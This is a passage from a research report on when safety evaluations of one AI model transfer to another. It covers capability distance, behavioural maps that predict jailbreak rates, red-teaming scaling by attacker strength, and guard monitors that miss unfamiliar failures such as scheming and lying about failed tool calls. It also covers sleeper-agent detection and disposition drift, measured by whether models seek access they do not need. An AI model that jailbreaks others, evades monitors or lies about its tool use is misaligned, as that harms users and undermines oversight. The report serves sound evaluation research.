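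The newest models are close to the top of the range that METR can measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The increase is 1.3 doublings, but the interval spans 3.6, so the measured distance between the models is much less certain than it looks on a chart. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, but few tasks in it were too hard for the latest models. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

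When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models fell less, which shrank the distance between them. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, however, doesn't change distances measured in doublings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error would matter more for a rule that applies above a fixed horizon, such as eight hours, than for a comparison of two models.

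*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR changed its tasks in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that need judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Two models that are far apart on tasks a program can check may therefore be close together on tasks that need judgment.

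Evaluators still describe some distances between frontier systems in words. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", relying mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. The judgment may be sound, but another evaluator could not reproduce it the way they could reproduce a leverage calculation.

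Converting one scale into another can introduce further error. Ho and colleagues convert their capability score, C, into a METR time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, fairly close to METR's own figures. But the formula describes METR's tidy software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in tasks, so it is a reason for caution in applying the scale to other kinds of work, not evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

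### Keeping more than one number

Principal component analysis, which chemists use to rotate their descriptors, also works on benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarises each model's scores with a few such components and relates them to training compute.

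The earlier example with three new models shows why the later components matter. With two standardised scores x and y, the components are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Model B, which is weak in general at −1.5 and strong at cyber tasks at 1.5, scores 0 on the first component, which is exactly average. On the second component it is 6.7 standard deviations from the average, because the twenty tested models hardly vary in that direction. Someone who kept only the first component because it explains 95% of the variation would therefore miss that Model B is unusual.

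A unit on a principal component usually reflects the spread of the models in the sample, so it changes when evaluators add or remove models. The components also have the same flaws as the original percentages. For example, if several of the benchmarks are nearly solved, a large improvement in ability will look small.

Profiles of task demands are meant to give each dimension a meaning that doesn't depend on the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates questions by how much they demand of abilities such as reasoning or subject knowledge. A model's profile records the level of each demand that it can usually meet, so one unit on a dimension is one level on a written rubric.

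If one model reaches level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and another reaches 2 and 4, their averages are equal but their profiles are 2.8 levels apart. The evaluator can also rate the demands of a harmful task and see which model comes closer to meeting them, which an overall index does not allow. The step from level 2 to level 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. This depends on how well the rubric's levels are spaced, which has to be checked against results.

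### How the setup changes the score

All these scales need test scores, and a score depends on both the model and the test setup. Suppose one model scores 70% on a benchmark with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to it, while a second model scores 80% with the standard setup. The first model ranks below or above the second depending on which of its two scores is used.

The first model scores below the second when both use the standard setup, but above the second model's standard score when it uses its adapted setup, so even the direction of the difference depends on the setup. If the scores were success rates, the Rasch model would give no finite estimate of the first model's lead, because a score of 100% implies infinite odds of success. The result would show only that the first model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

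Using one setup for every model keeps the comparison consistent but may understate what some models can do. METR instead tries each new model on a small set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold for it, and then runs the main test. The results come closer to what each model can do, but part of any measured distance may then reflect how well METR chose the scaffolds. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources also come from different setups.

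For safety purposes, the relevant setup is often the best one a user could build. Anthropic's policy called for testing versions of the model without safety mechanisms that could hide its capabilities, and for taking into account the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. An evaluator comparing two systems should at least report the distance under both a common setup and the strongest known setup for each. A large difference between the two distances would mean that the setup should be treated as a separate descriptor.

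### Capability distance and safety results

Capability distance predicts at least one kind of safety result fairly well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to get other language models to comply with harmful requests. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. They counted an attacker as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

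The capability gap δ is the attacker's log odds of a correct answer on the exam minus the target's. For a typical target, the success rate followed

log(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

An attacker that scores 62% on the exam would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%. The curve for one family of targets, Qwen2.5, also closely matched results for the most capable commercial models, which the researchers had not used to fit it. A rule for transferring safety evidence needs this kind of held-out test, although the researchers did not hold out models by generation.

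Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training was the reason. Like the reactive substance with an ordinary log Kow, these models departed from the prediction, but on the safe side. A model with unusually light safety training could be easier to attack than its scores predict, by just as wide a margin. The researchers suggest that the compute used for safety training might be a better descriptor of a target's defences, but developers rarely disclose it.

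The equation also shows how a red-teaming result can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Suppose testers use the attacker that scores 62% against the target that scores 80%, and succeed on 9% of requests. If someone later releases an attacker that scores 80%, the predicted success rate rises to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems when a much stronger open model comes out. The domain for red-teaming evidence should also include a limit on the attacker's capability.

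The best measure of capability also depends on the outcome being predicted. Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores on social-science questions than on science and mathematics questions. The researchers speculate that persuasion helps, but caution that the correlation doesn't establish this. Strong models do better on nearly everything, so the correlations were high for every subject.

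Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined a wider range of safety benchmarks and found that many mostly track general capability. Panfilov and colleagues note that this analysis was the first to quantify how jailbreaking success falls as capability rises. When a safety measure tracks capability in this way, capability distance should predict the new system's result well. But a good score is then little evidence that the developer made the model safer, since a more capable model would have scored better anyway.

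An evaluator can separate safety from capability by predicting the safety score from capability and examining the variation left unexplained. If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, only 19% of the variation is left, and noise in the tests may account for much of it. If the correlation is 0.3, capability explains just 9% of the variation, and the evaluator needs other descriptors, such as behavioural distance, which compares how systems respond to the same prompts.

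### Tests that lapse as capability rises

A safety test has its own applicability domain. It may measure the intended property in the models its designers studied but measure something else, or nothing, in a more capable model. The new model's results would then be hard to interpret even if the evaluator ran the test perfectly.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example. A natural language autoencoder is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Auditors use it to look for things the other model knows but does not report. To test how well it works, Bazzani and Mossing needed questions about such things. They chose three facts that a model might infer from a text: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English.

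The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, these questions in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately when given descriptions of its own internal activity than when given the text. The model apparently contained information that it could not report directly, so the questions were a fair test of the autoencoder.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately from the text alone. This left less unreported knowledge for an autoencoder to reveal, so the questions no longer served their purpose. An auditor who used them anyway might find that the descriptions added nothing and wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden knowledge or that the autoencoder did not work on it.

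Bazzani and Mossing expect the questions to remain valid for models about as capable as Qwen3-8B, so they define the domain by distance in capability. They also give a more direct check, which is to ask the new model the questions and confirm that it can't reliably answer them. The direct check is better because the questions did not all lose validity to the same degree. Opus 4.8 was much less accurate about the age of blog authors than about the other two facts, and a single capability cut-off would treat all three alike.

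Their other tests have similar conditions. One examines whether an autoencoder can tell when a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and it works on any model that sometimes follows such hints. Another looks for signs that a model knows it has made something up, and it requires a model that makes things up reasonably often in the chosen scenarios. An evaluator can check each condition with a few trial runs before comparing scores. If the new model never follows the hints or never invents an answer, the corresponding test needs new questions or scenarios before it can measure anything.

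## Distance in behaviour and internal structure

Two systems with the same score can behave differently. Suppose two models each comply with 20 of 100 harmful requests. One may comply mostly with requests about fraud and the other with requests for malware, so they might have no failures in common. A safeguard designed around the first model's failures could then do little for the second. Compliance rates and capability scores don't show this difference because they are totals.

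Behavioural distance is the difference between two systems' individual responses to the same prompts. An evaluator has to run at least a few prompts on the new system to calculate it, so the measure can reduce testing but not replace it.

### From answers to a map

The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) is a way of turning behavioural distances into positions on a map. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used it to predict how often models give in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The method has five steps:

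1. Send the same m prompts to every model.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. If a model answered a prompt several times, average the vectors for that prompt.
4. For each pair of models, compute the distance D = √((1/m) Σ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖²), where aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' average vectors for prompt j.
5. Give each model a position in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between positions match the values of D as closely as possible.

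Suppose there are two prompts, every refusal has the vector (1, 0) and every compliant answer has the vector (0, 1):

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | refuses | refuses | 0% |
| Model Q | refuses | complies | 50% |
| Model R | complies | refuses | 50% |

Model P is √(2/2) = 1 away from each of the other models. The distance between Q and R is √(4/2) ≈ 1.41, so the two models with equal scores are the furthest apart. A two-dimensional map can show these three distances exactly. With dozens of real models, the fit is approximate, and Helm and colleagues mostly used eight dimensions.

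The evaluator then predicts a new model's jailbreak rate from the rates of known models, giving the most weight to those nearby on the map. Drawing the map requires no safety scores, so the evaluator can place a new model on it before anyone has graded the model's answers.

A model's position on the map depends on the prompts used. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), which works out when the estimated positions are reliable, describes these positions as representations of models in the context of a set of queries. Two models that are close on a map based on single chat messages may be far apart on one based on agent tasks.

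Chance also affects the distances. Helm and colleagues collected one answer from each of 82 models to each of 2,622 prompts, about 215,000 answers in total, with the models set to vary their wording at random. The averaging in step 3 therefore had no effect, and the distance between two runs of the same model would not have been zero.

### Predicting jailbreak rates

The 82 models came from 24 providers. Of the 2,622 prompts, 2,368 were harmful requests in 11 categories and 254 were harmless. Three models returned too many errors, which left 79 for the prediction tests. The researchers split these at random into 50 known models and 29 treated as new, and repeated this 200 times.

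One task was to find the quarter of models most susceptible to jailbreaks. The best method had an average precision of 0.94 using 50 prompts for each new model, about 98% fewer than the full set. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25.

That method combined the map with a direct test, which counts how many of the 50 prompts succeed. The map alone scored 0.87, and the direct test had most of the weight in the combination. Adding the map reduced the average error in the predicted jailbreak rate by about 5 percentage points at five prompts, but by only about 0.3 points at 50. The map is most useful when the evaluator can run only a few prompts, because the text of an answer contains more information than a result of success or failure.

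Simpler methods also did fairly well. One baseline, which requires no prompts, predicted that a new model's rate would equal the average for known models from the same provider. The combined method needed up to five prompts to beat it. As the number of prompts grew, the direct test alone became about as accurate as the combined method.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compared the map with a Rasch model from item response theory as well as with the direct test. On a mathematics benchmark, the average errors, in percentage points, were:

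| Prompts | Direct test | Rasch model | Map alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |

The map's error started much lower than that of the other methods, but it levelled off while theirs kept falling. The map performed worst on mathematics, while on translation it still had the lowest error at 64 prompts.

In the jailbreak study, a map drawn only from harmless prompts predicted jailbreak rates about as well as a map drawn from a typical harmful category. This could let evaluators avoid sending dangerous requests. But the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in form or style, so the map may have reflected how readily each model refuses anything that looks suspicious. Ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or holiday plans, might be much less useful for predicting jailbreak rates.

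The predicted rate also depends on how the evaluator defines a successful jailbreak. Helm and colleagues mainly used a keyword rule, which counted any answer of at least ten characters as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases. By this rule, 51% of attempts succeeded on average. When GPT-4o-mini judged a sample of the answers, the figure was 23%. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so either could help an evaluator decide which models to examine first.

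The researchers repeated the exercise on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). The jailbreak rate ranged from 22% to 80%. DKPS could distinguish the resulting configurations, and the combined method reached an average precision of 0.86 with 50 prompts.

### Random splits and new generations

Random splits mostly test interpolation. For example, the collection includes three versions of GPT-4o. When one of them was among the 29 "new" models, there was an 87% chance that at least one of the others was among the 50 known ones. Helm and colleagues did not hold out the newest models, the strongest models or all the models from one provider. Their results support using the map for another model of a familiar kind, but do not show how well it would work for a new generation.

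Helm, Johnson and Priebe set a harder test by hiding every model in a family at once. They also state the method's assumption that two models' scores differ by at most γ times the distance between the models, for some fixed number γ. If γ were 20 percentage points per unit of distance, a new model 0.1 units from a tested one would score within two percentage points of it. An evaluator could set a cut-off directly from this rule, but γ is hard to know for models unlike any tested so far. No value of γ would work for log Kow in the fish example, because log Kow does not measure reactivity.

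Helm, Johnson and Priebe also acknowledge that a nearest-neighbour prediction, as an average of known scores, can never be higher than the highest of them. If no reference model has a jailbreak rate above 60%, the method cannot predict 70% for a new one. They reply that most people who evaluate models are not working at the frontier. That is fair for ordinary benchmarks, but the need to know whether old safety evidence still applies is greatest among frontier developers.

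A later version of the method does not require every model to answer the same prompts. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, compare answers to different prompts and give more weight to pairs of prompts with similar meanings. In one collection of 45 models, the average error with a single answer per task was 7 points, compared with 22 for the direct test, even when all models from the same developer were hidden. This could help evaluators use public safety results, which often come from different sets of prompts.

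Holding out one developer's models is different from holding out a whole generation, because models of the same age from other companies remain in the reference set. The researchers also removed data at random, although they note that gaps in real evaluation records depend on a model's developer, release date and expected performance. None of the three studies held out the newest or strongest models, so DKPS remains untested in the case that matters most for reusing safety evidence.

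### Safeguards from nearby models

Helm, Liu and Yang also tested whether a safeguard chosen for one model works on others. Each safeguard was an example of a model refusing a harmful request, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers chose the most effective of 220 examples, then tried it on other models.

For 30 target models, one study compared a safeguard from the nearest model on the map with one from a random model by the same provider. According to the keyword rule, the nearest model's safeguard reduced the jailbreak rate by 32.7 percentage points and the random model's by 28.6. With a language model as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Choosing the nearest model therefore helped, but perhaps by only about one point.

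Safeguards worked less well as distance increased. Under the keyword rule, the correlation across ten bands of distance was −0.88 with the original distances D. With distances from a two-dimensional map, it was only −0.44, which could easily be chance. An evaluator who wants a cut-off should therefore check whether reducing the distances to two dimensions has discarded useful information.

The safeguards also made models refuse harmless requests. In the models for which the researchers had chosen the safeguards, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the keyword rule. Compliance with harmful requests under new attacks fell by about as much, so much of what transferred between nearby models may have been a general tendency to refuse.

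### Similarity of errors

An evaluator can also compare which questions two models get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e)

Here c is how often the two models choose the same answer, and e is how often they would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each model gets half of a set of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 25% of questions and both wrong on another 25%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both got wrong, so e is about 0.33. If they actually agree on 60% of questions, κ is 0.4. If each is right exactly when the other is wrong, they never agree and κ is −0.5, even though their scores are equal.

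CAPA needs each model's answer to each question, and many benchmarks don't publish these answers. It can use the probabilities a model assigns to the options but doesn't need them, so it works for models that outsiders can only query. It was designed for multiple-choice questions, but most harmful requests call for free text.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Language models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If the same bias affects safety scoring, a new system could look safer than its predecessor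 because its mistakes are more like the judge's. The study tested knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't establish a link between CAPA, its measure of how similar models' mistakes are, and rates of harmful behaviour.

Similarity in meaning can differ from similarity in errors, which is a problem for a map based on meaning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares the structure of answers by compressing them. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together, their distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. Answers that share more structure compress better together, which makes their distance smaller. The paper then removes the effects of length and of how often each character appears.

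One study measured the compression-based distance between 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts, and checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer errors, and the correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.22 after accounting for capability and similarity of meaning. Distance in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once compression-based distance was held fixed. The effect is modest and concerns wrong answers rather than harm, but it is a reason to test more than one kind of behavioural distance.

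### Similarity inside the models

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models represent the same texts internally. The evaluator runs the texts through both models and records their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. For each model, the evaluator then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. After centring the tables so that their averages are zero, CKA measures how well they match:

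CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ/√(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

K and L are the two centred tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the result runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment. The models can have different numbers of neurons because both tables have one row and one column per text.

Rotating or uniformly rescaling one model's activations also leaves CKA unchanged. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains that this is useful because separately trained models may perform the same computation with different neurons. But CKA doesn't identify which features the models share. Two models could organise nearly all texts in the same way and still differ in the small part of their activity that governs refusals.

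*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) linked a related measure to a safety outcome in 20 open models from three families. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much these lists overlapped between models. Pairs of models with more overlap tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

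No pair of models with high internal overlap had low transfer of jailbreaks, but some pairs with low overlap were still both vulnerable to strong ones. If a new model is internally close to one with a known weakness, an evaluator should expect the same attacks to work. A large internal distance between the two models is much weaker evidence that the attacks will fail.

These comparisons require access to activations, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. Model diffing, which looks for specific internal differences instead of producing one number, requires the same access. One tool is the crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with a common set of features and so reveals features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) credits earlier model diffing with revealing mechanisms behind emergent misalignment,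 in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, and behind "sleeper agents" with hidden behaviours. It extends the method to models with different architectures, which matters because a new generation of models often has a new architecture. Evaluators could use a feature found this way to choose what to test next, which they cannot do with a CKA score.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

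Developers often need to know whether an update has made old results unreliable, but outsiders may first need to find out whether there has been an update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that needs only normal access to a model. It repeatedly sends the model a fixed set of ordinary prompts and tests whether the pattern of answers has changed. A detected change is a reason to check the safety evidence, though it may be harmless, such as a new style of formatting.

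An average can improve while some individual answers get worse. Suppose an old version refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a new one refuses 93. The new version may refuse eight requests that the old one complied with, but comply with five that the old one refused. Its negative flip rate, the share of previously good answers that have become bad, would then be 5/90, or about 6%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict such flips in mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. They used open models because most of their measures require output probabilities or activations. They could calculate one measure, the distance between the two versions' internal representations of the same text, for only three of the updates because the others changed the size of the representation. No measure worked best for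 every task and update. The model's own confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the output probabilities had shifted helped more often on harder mathematics and code. All the outcomes were right or wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the same signals would identify lost refusals.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured safety behaviour directly, first running a null test to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Two sets of answers from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would seek access it didn't need. Any smaller difference between versions could easily be noise. The smallest change a test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors,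 so halving it takes four times as many questions. In one comparison, a test with 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only a change of 15 points or more, and detecting a 5-point change would take about 300 requests.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice of which a chosen share was subtly harmful. The table shows how much less often it gave the safe answer on self-interest than a version trained only on correct advice, in percentage points:

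| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the answers of the model trained on 75% harmful advice were indistinguishable from those of the model trained on correct advice. But activation readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, as did the answers with reasoning off. An evaluator who compared only answers from the default setting, with reasoning on, would have measured almost no distance between two models that differed greatly with reasoning off.

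Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, in two small models, and ordinary updates may have much smaller effects. But operators sometimes switch reasoning off to save time and money. An evaluator without access to activations can still run the same safety prompts with reasoning on and off, and measure the distance between versions in each setting.

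## Out-of-distribution measures from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if they come from a different source or follow a different pattern than its training or test data. OOD detection methods usually work with one fixed model and estimate whether each new input is unlike what that model has seen. A hospital could use such a method to flag X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner, so that a doctor reads them instead of the model.

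Standard out-of-distribution detectors compare an input with a model's training data. An evaluator who wants to reuse safety evidence needs to know whether existing test results apply to a new model. The detectors can't show this, because a prompt can resemble the new model's training data even if the model is unlike any that evaluators have tested.

An evaluator can apply out-of-distribution measures to safety evidence in two ways. One is to compare the prompts in the safety tests with the prompts people send in real use. The other is to treat each model as a data point and measure how far a new model lies from the rest. A thorough evaluator would do both, because the first method can't detect a change of model and the second can't detect a change of users.

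### Confidence, energy and feature distance

A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The simplest detector flags an input if the model's highest class probability for it is low. Some chemists similarly set aside predictions with a probability near 0.5.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives one image logits of 12 and 2, and another image logits of 6 and −4. The highest probability is 99.995% for both, although the second image produced much lower logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes a score that keeps this information:

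E = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T)

With T = 1, the two images have energies of about −12 and −6. Familiar inputs tend to have more negative energy, so the second image looks more foreign. In the paper's own example, a familiar image and a foreign one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Other detectors use features, which are the activations in one of the network's last layers. They compute Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances from these features, much as chemists do from descriptors.

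Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different source. Confidence and energy reflect the classifier's certainty about a label, and feature distance reflects whether the input produces unusual features. The researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Because the network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, it gave them similar features. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a picture from the training classes about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like log Kow in the fish example, the features lacked the relevant information.

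Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant features can obscure it. Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis detection by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed examples of the foreign data to find those directions, and the best directions for one foreign data set made detection worse on others. Someone choosing descriptors for AI systems has the same difficulty, since the useful ones depend on how the next system will differ.

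### Foreign data that look more likely

A generative model estimates the probability of a whole input, but it can assign a higher probability to foreign data than to data like its training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each number in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. It needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers.

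Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the location and variance of the data. Suppose genuine data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 independent directions. The density is highest at the centre, but a typical data point is about 10 units away because small deviations in many directions add up. Foreign data bunched within two units of the centre would therefore get a higher likelihood than nearly all the genuine data. A density estimate with many descriptors could likewise rate an AI system as very familiar because it is average on every descriptor, even if no tested system has that profile.

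### Detectors on language models

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming and lying about failed tool calls. They set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. One guard caught 90.8% of familiar failures but an average of only 38.8% of the unfamiliar ones.

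Adding two OOD detectors raised the average to 45.7%. One used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations, and the other used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. But the combination still caught about 2% or less of the unsafe conversations in three of the seven categories, which involved insecure code and deception about tools. In a separate comparison, a small guard with a detector did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without one.

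The detectors also flagged harmless conversations. The guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%, and it still caught as many of the unfamiliar failures. An evaluator may similarly gain more from a few tests in a new setting than from a better distance formula.

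Results on other data vary widely. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of LLaMA models which found that language models are effective OOD detectors even without fine-tuning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gave GPT-2 texts with and without typing errors and found only weak agreement among three OOD scores. Outside language, *MOOD* (2026) tested OOD detectors for materials predictions in 264 settings. Every detector that had no OOD examples to learn from had a median result within 0.01 of chance.

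Part of the variation depends on how unfamiliar the data are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes near-OOD data, which closely resemble the familiar data, as the hardest and most safety-relevant case. An updated version of a known model is probably near-OOD. Benchmarks can also exaggerate success. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one inflated gain to recognising the dataset rather than novelty. A detector for unfamiliar AI models could similarly recognise a developer's house style rather than novelty.

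### Test prompts and real prompts

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries on a measure based on shared words. A neural measure gave almost the same figures. The paper concludes that finding no harm on such a benchmark tells us nothing about real use without a further assumption linking the two.

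This gap does not show that the benchmarks are bad, because most people ask chatbots for nothing harmful, and the test prompts might still closely resemble real attacks. The researchers could not check this because they knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

The prompts people send also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures how far user prompts move from those used in fine-tuning, and how performance changes as a result. An evaluator could measure how far prompts drift from those in a set of safety tests in the same way.

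Developers can narrow the gap by testing with real prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers assessed their forecasts across several GPT-5-series launches, and made those for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcomes. They excluded business accounts, coding agents, file attachments and users who had not agreed to such use of their data. They state that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic, which is close to declaring an applicability domain. Few outside evaluators have access to such traffic, although the researchers also tried the method on public data.

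### Each model as a data point

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AISI and other institutions, reports a test similar to the one on hidden generations proposed earlier, but for capability instead of safety. The researchers predicted how well new models would do on hard questions from how they solved easy ones. The reference set was seven or eight models from one half-year, and the targets were eight models from the next.

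The best method used a language model to compare pairs of solutions. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model matches the reference average. Its errors, unlike those of the other methods, did not grow as the new models became more capable than the strongest reference model.

The same method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, its error was 0.24 for ordinary models released in that period and 6.20 for the reasoning models, whose ability it badly underestimated. Hiding the text of their reasoning only halved the error. How a model wrote its solutions no longer indicated its ability in the same way, and no test on older models could have shown this.

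A few direct tests of the new model can help more than elaborate predictions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. A baseline that tested each model on a random subset of the questions beat all but one of the more complex methods. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few scores from a new model improved their predictions more than data on additional older models did.

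### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do on a new collection of cases. The rule might predict, from a system's descriptors, whether the system will pass a safety test. The limit is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ

The evaluator can estimate the error on old cases from held-out results.

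Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules of the same kind, between the share of old cases on which the two rules disagree and the share of new cases on which they disagree. In the earlier example with twenty models, a rule based on cyber skill nearly agreed with one based on general capability, except on Model B. If two such rules disagreed on 4% of old systems and 30% of new ones, ½d would be at least 0.26.

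Estimating a divergence doesn't require any safety results. The evaluator marks each case as old or new and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a simpler version of the divergence,

d = 2(1 − a − b)

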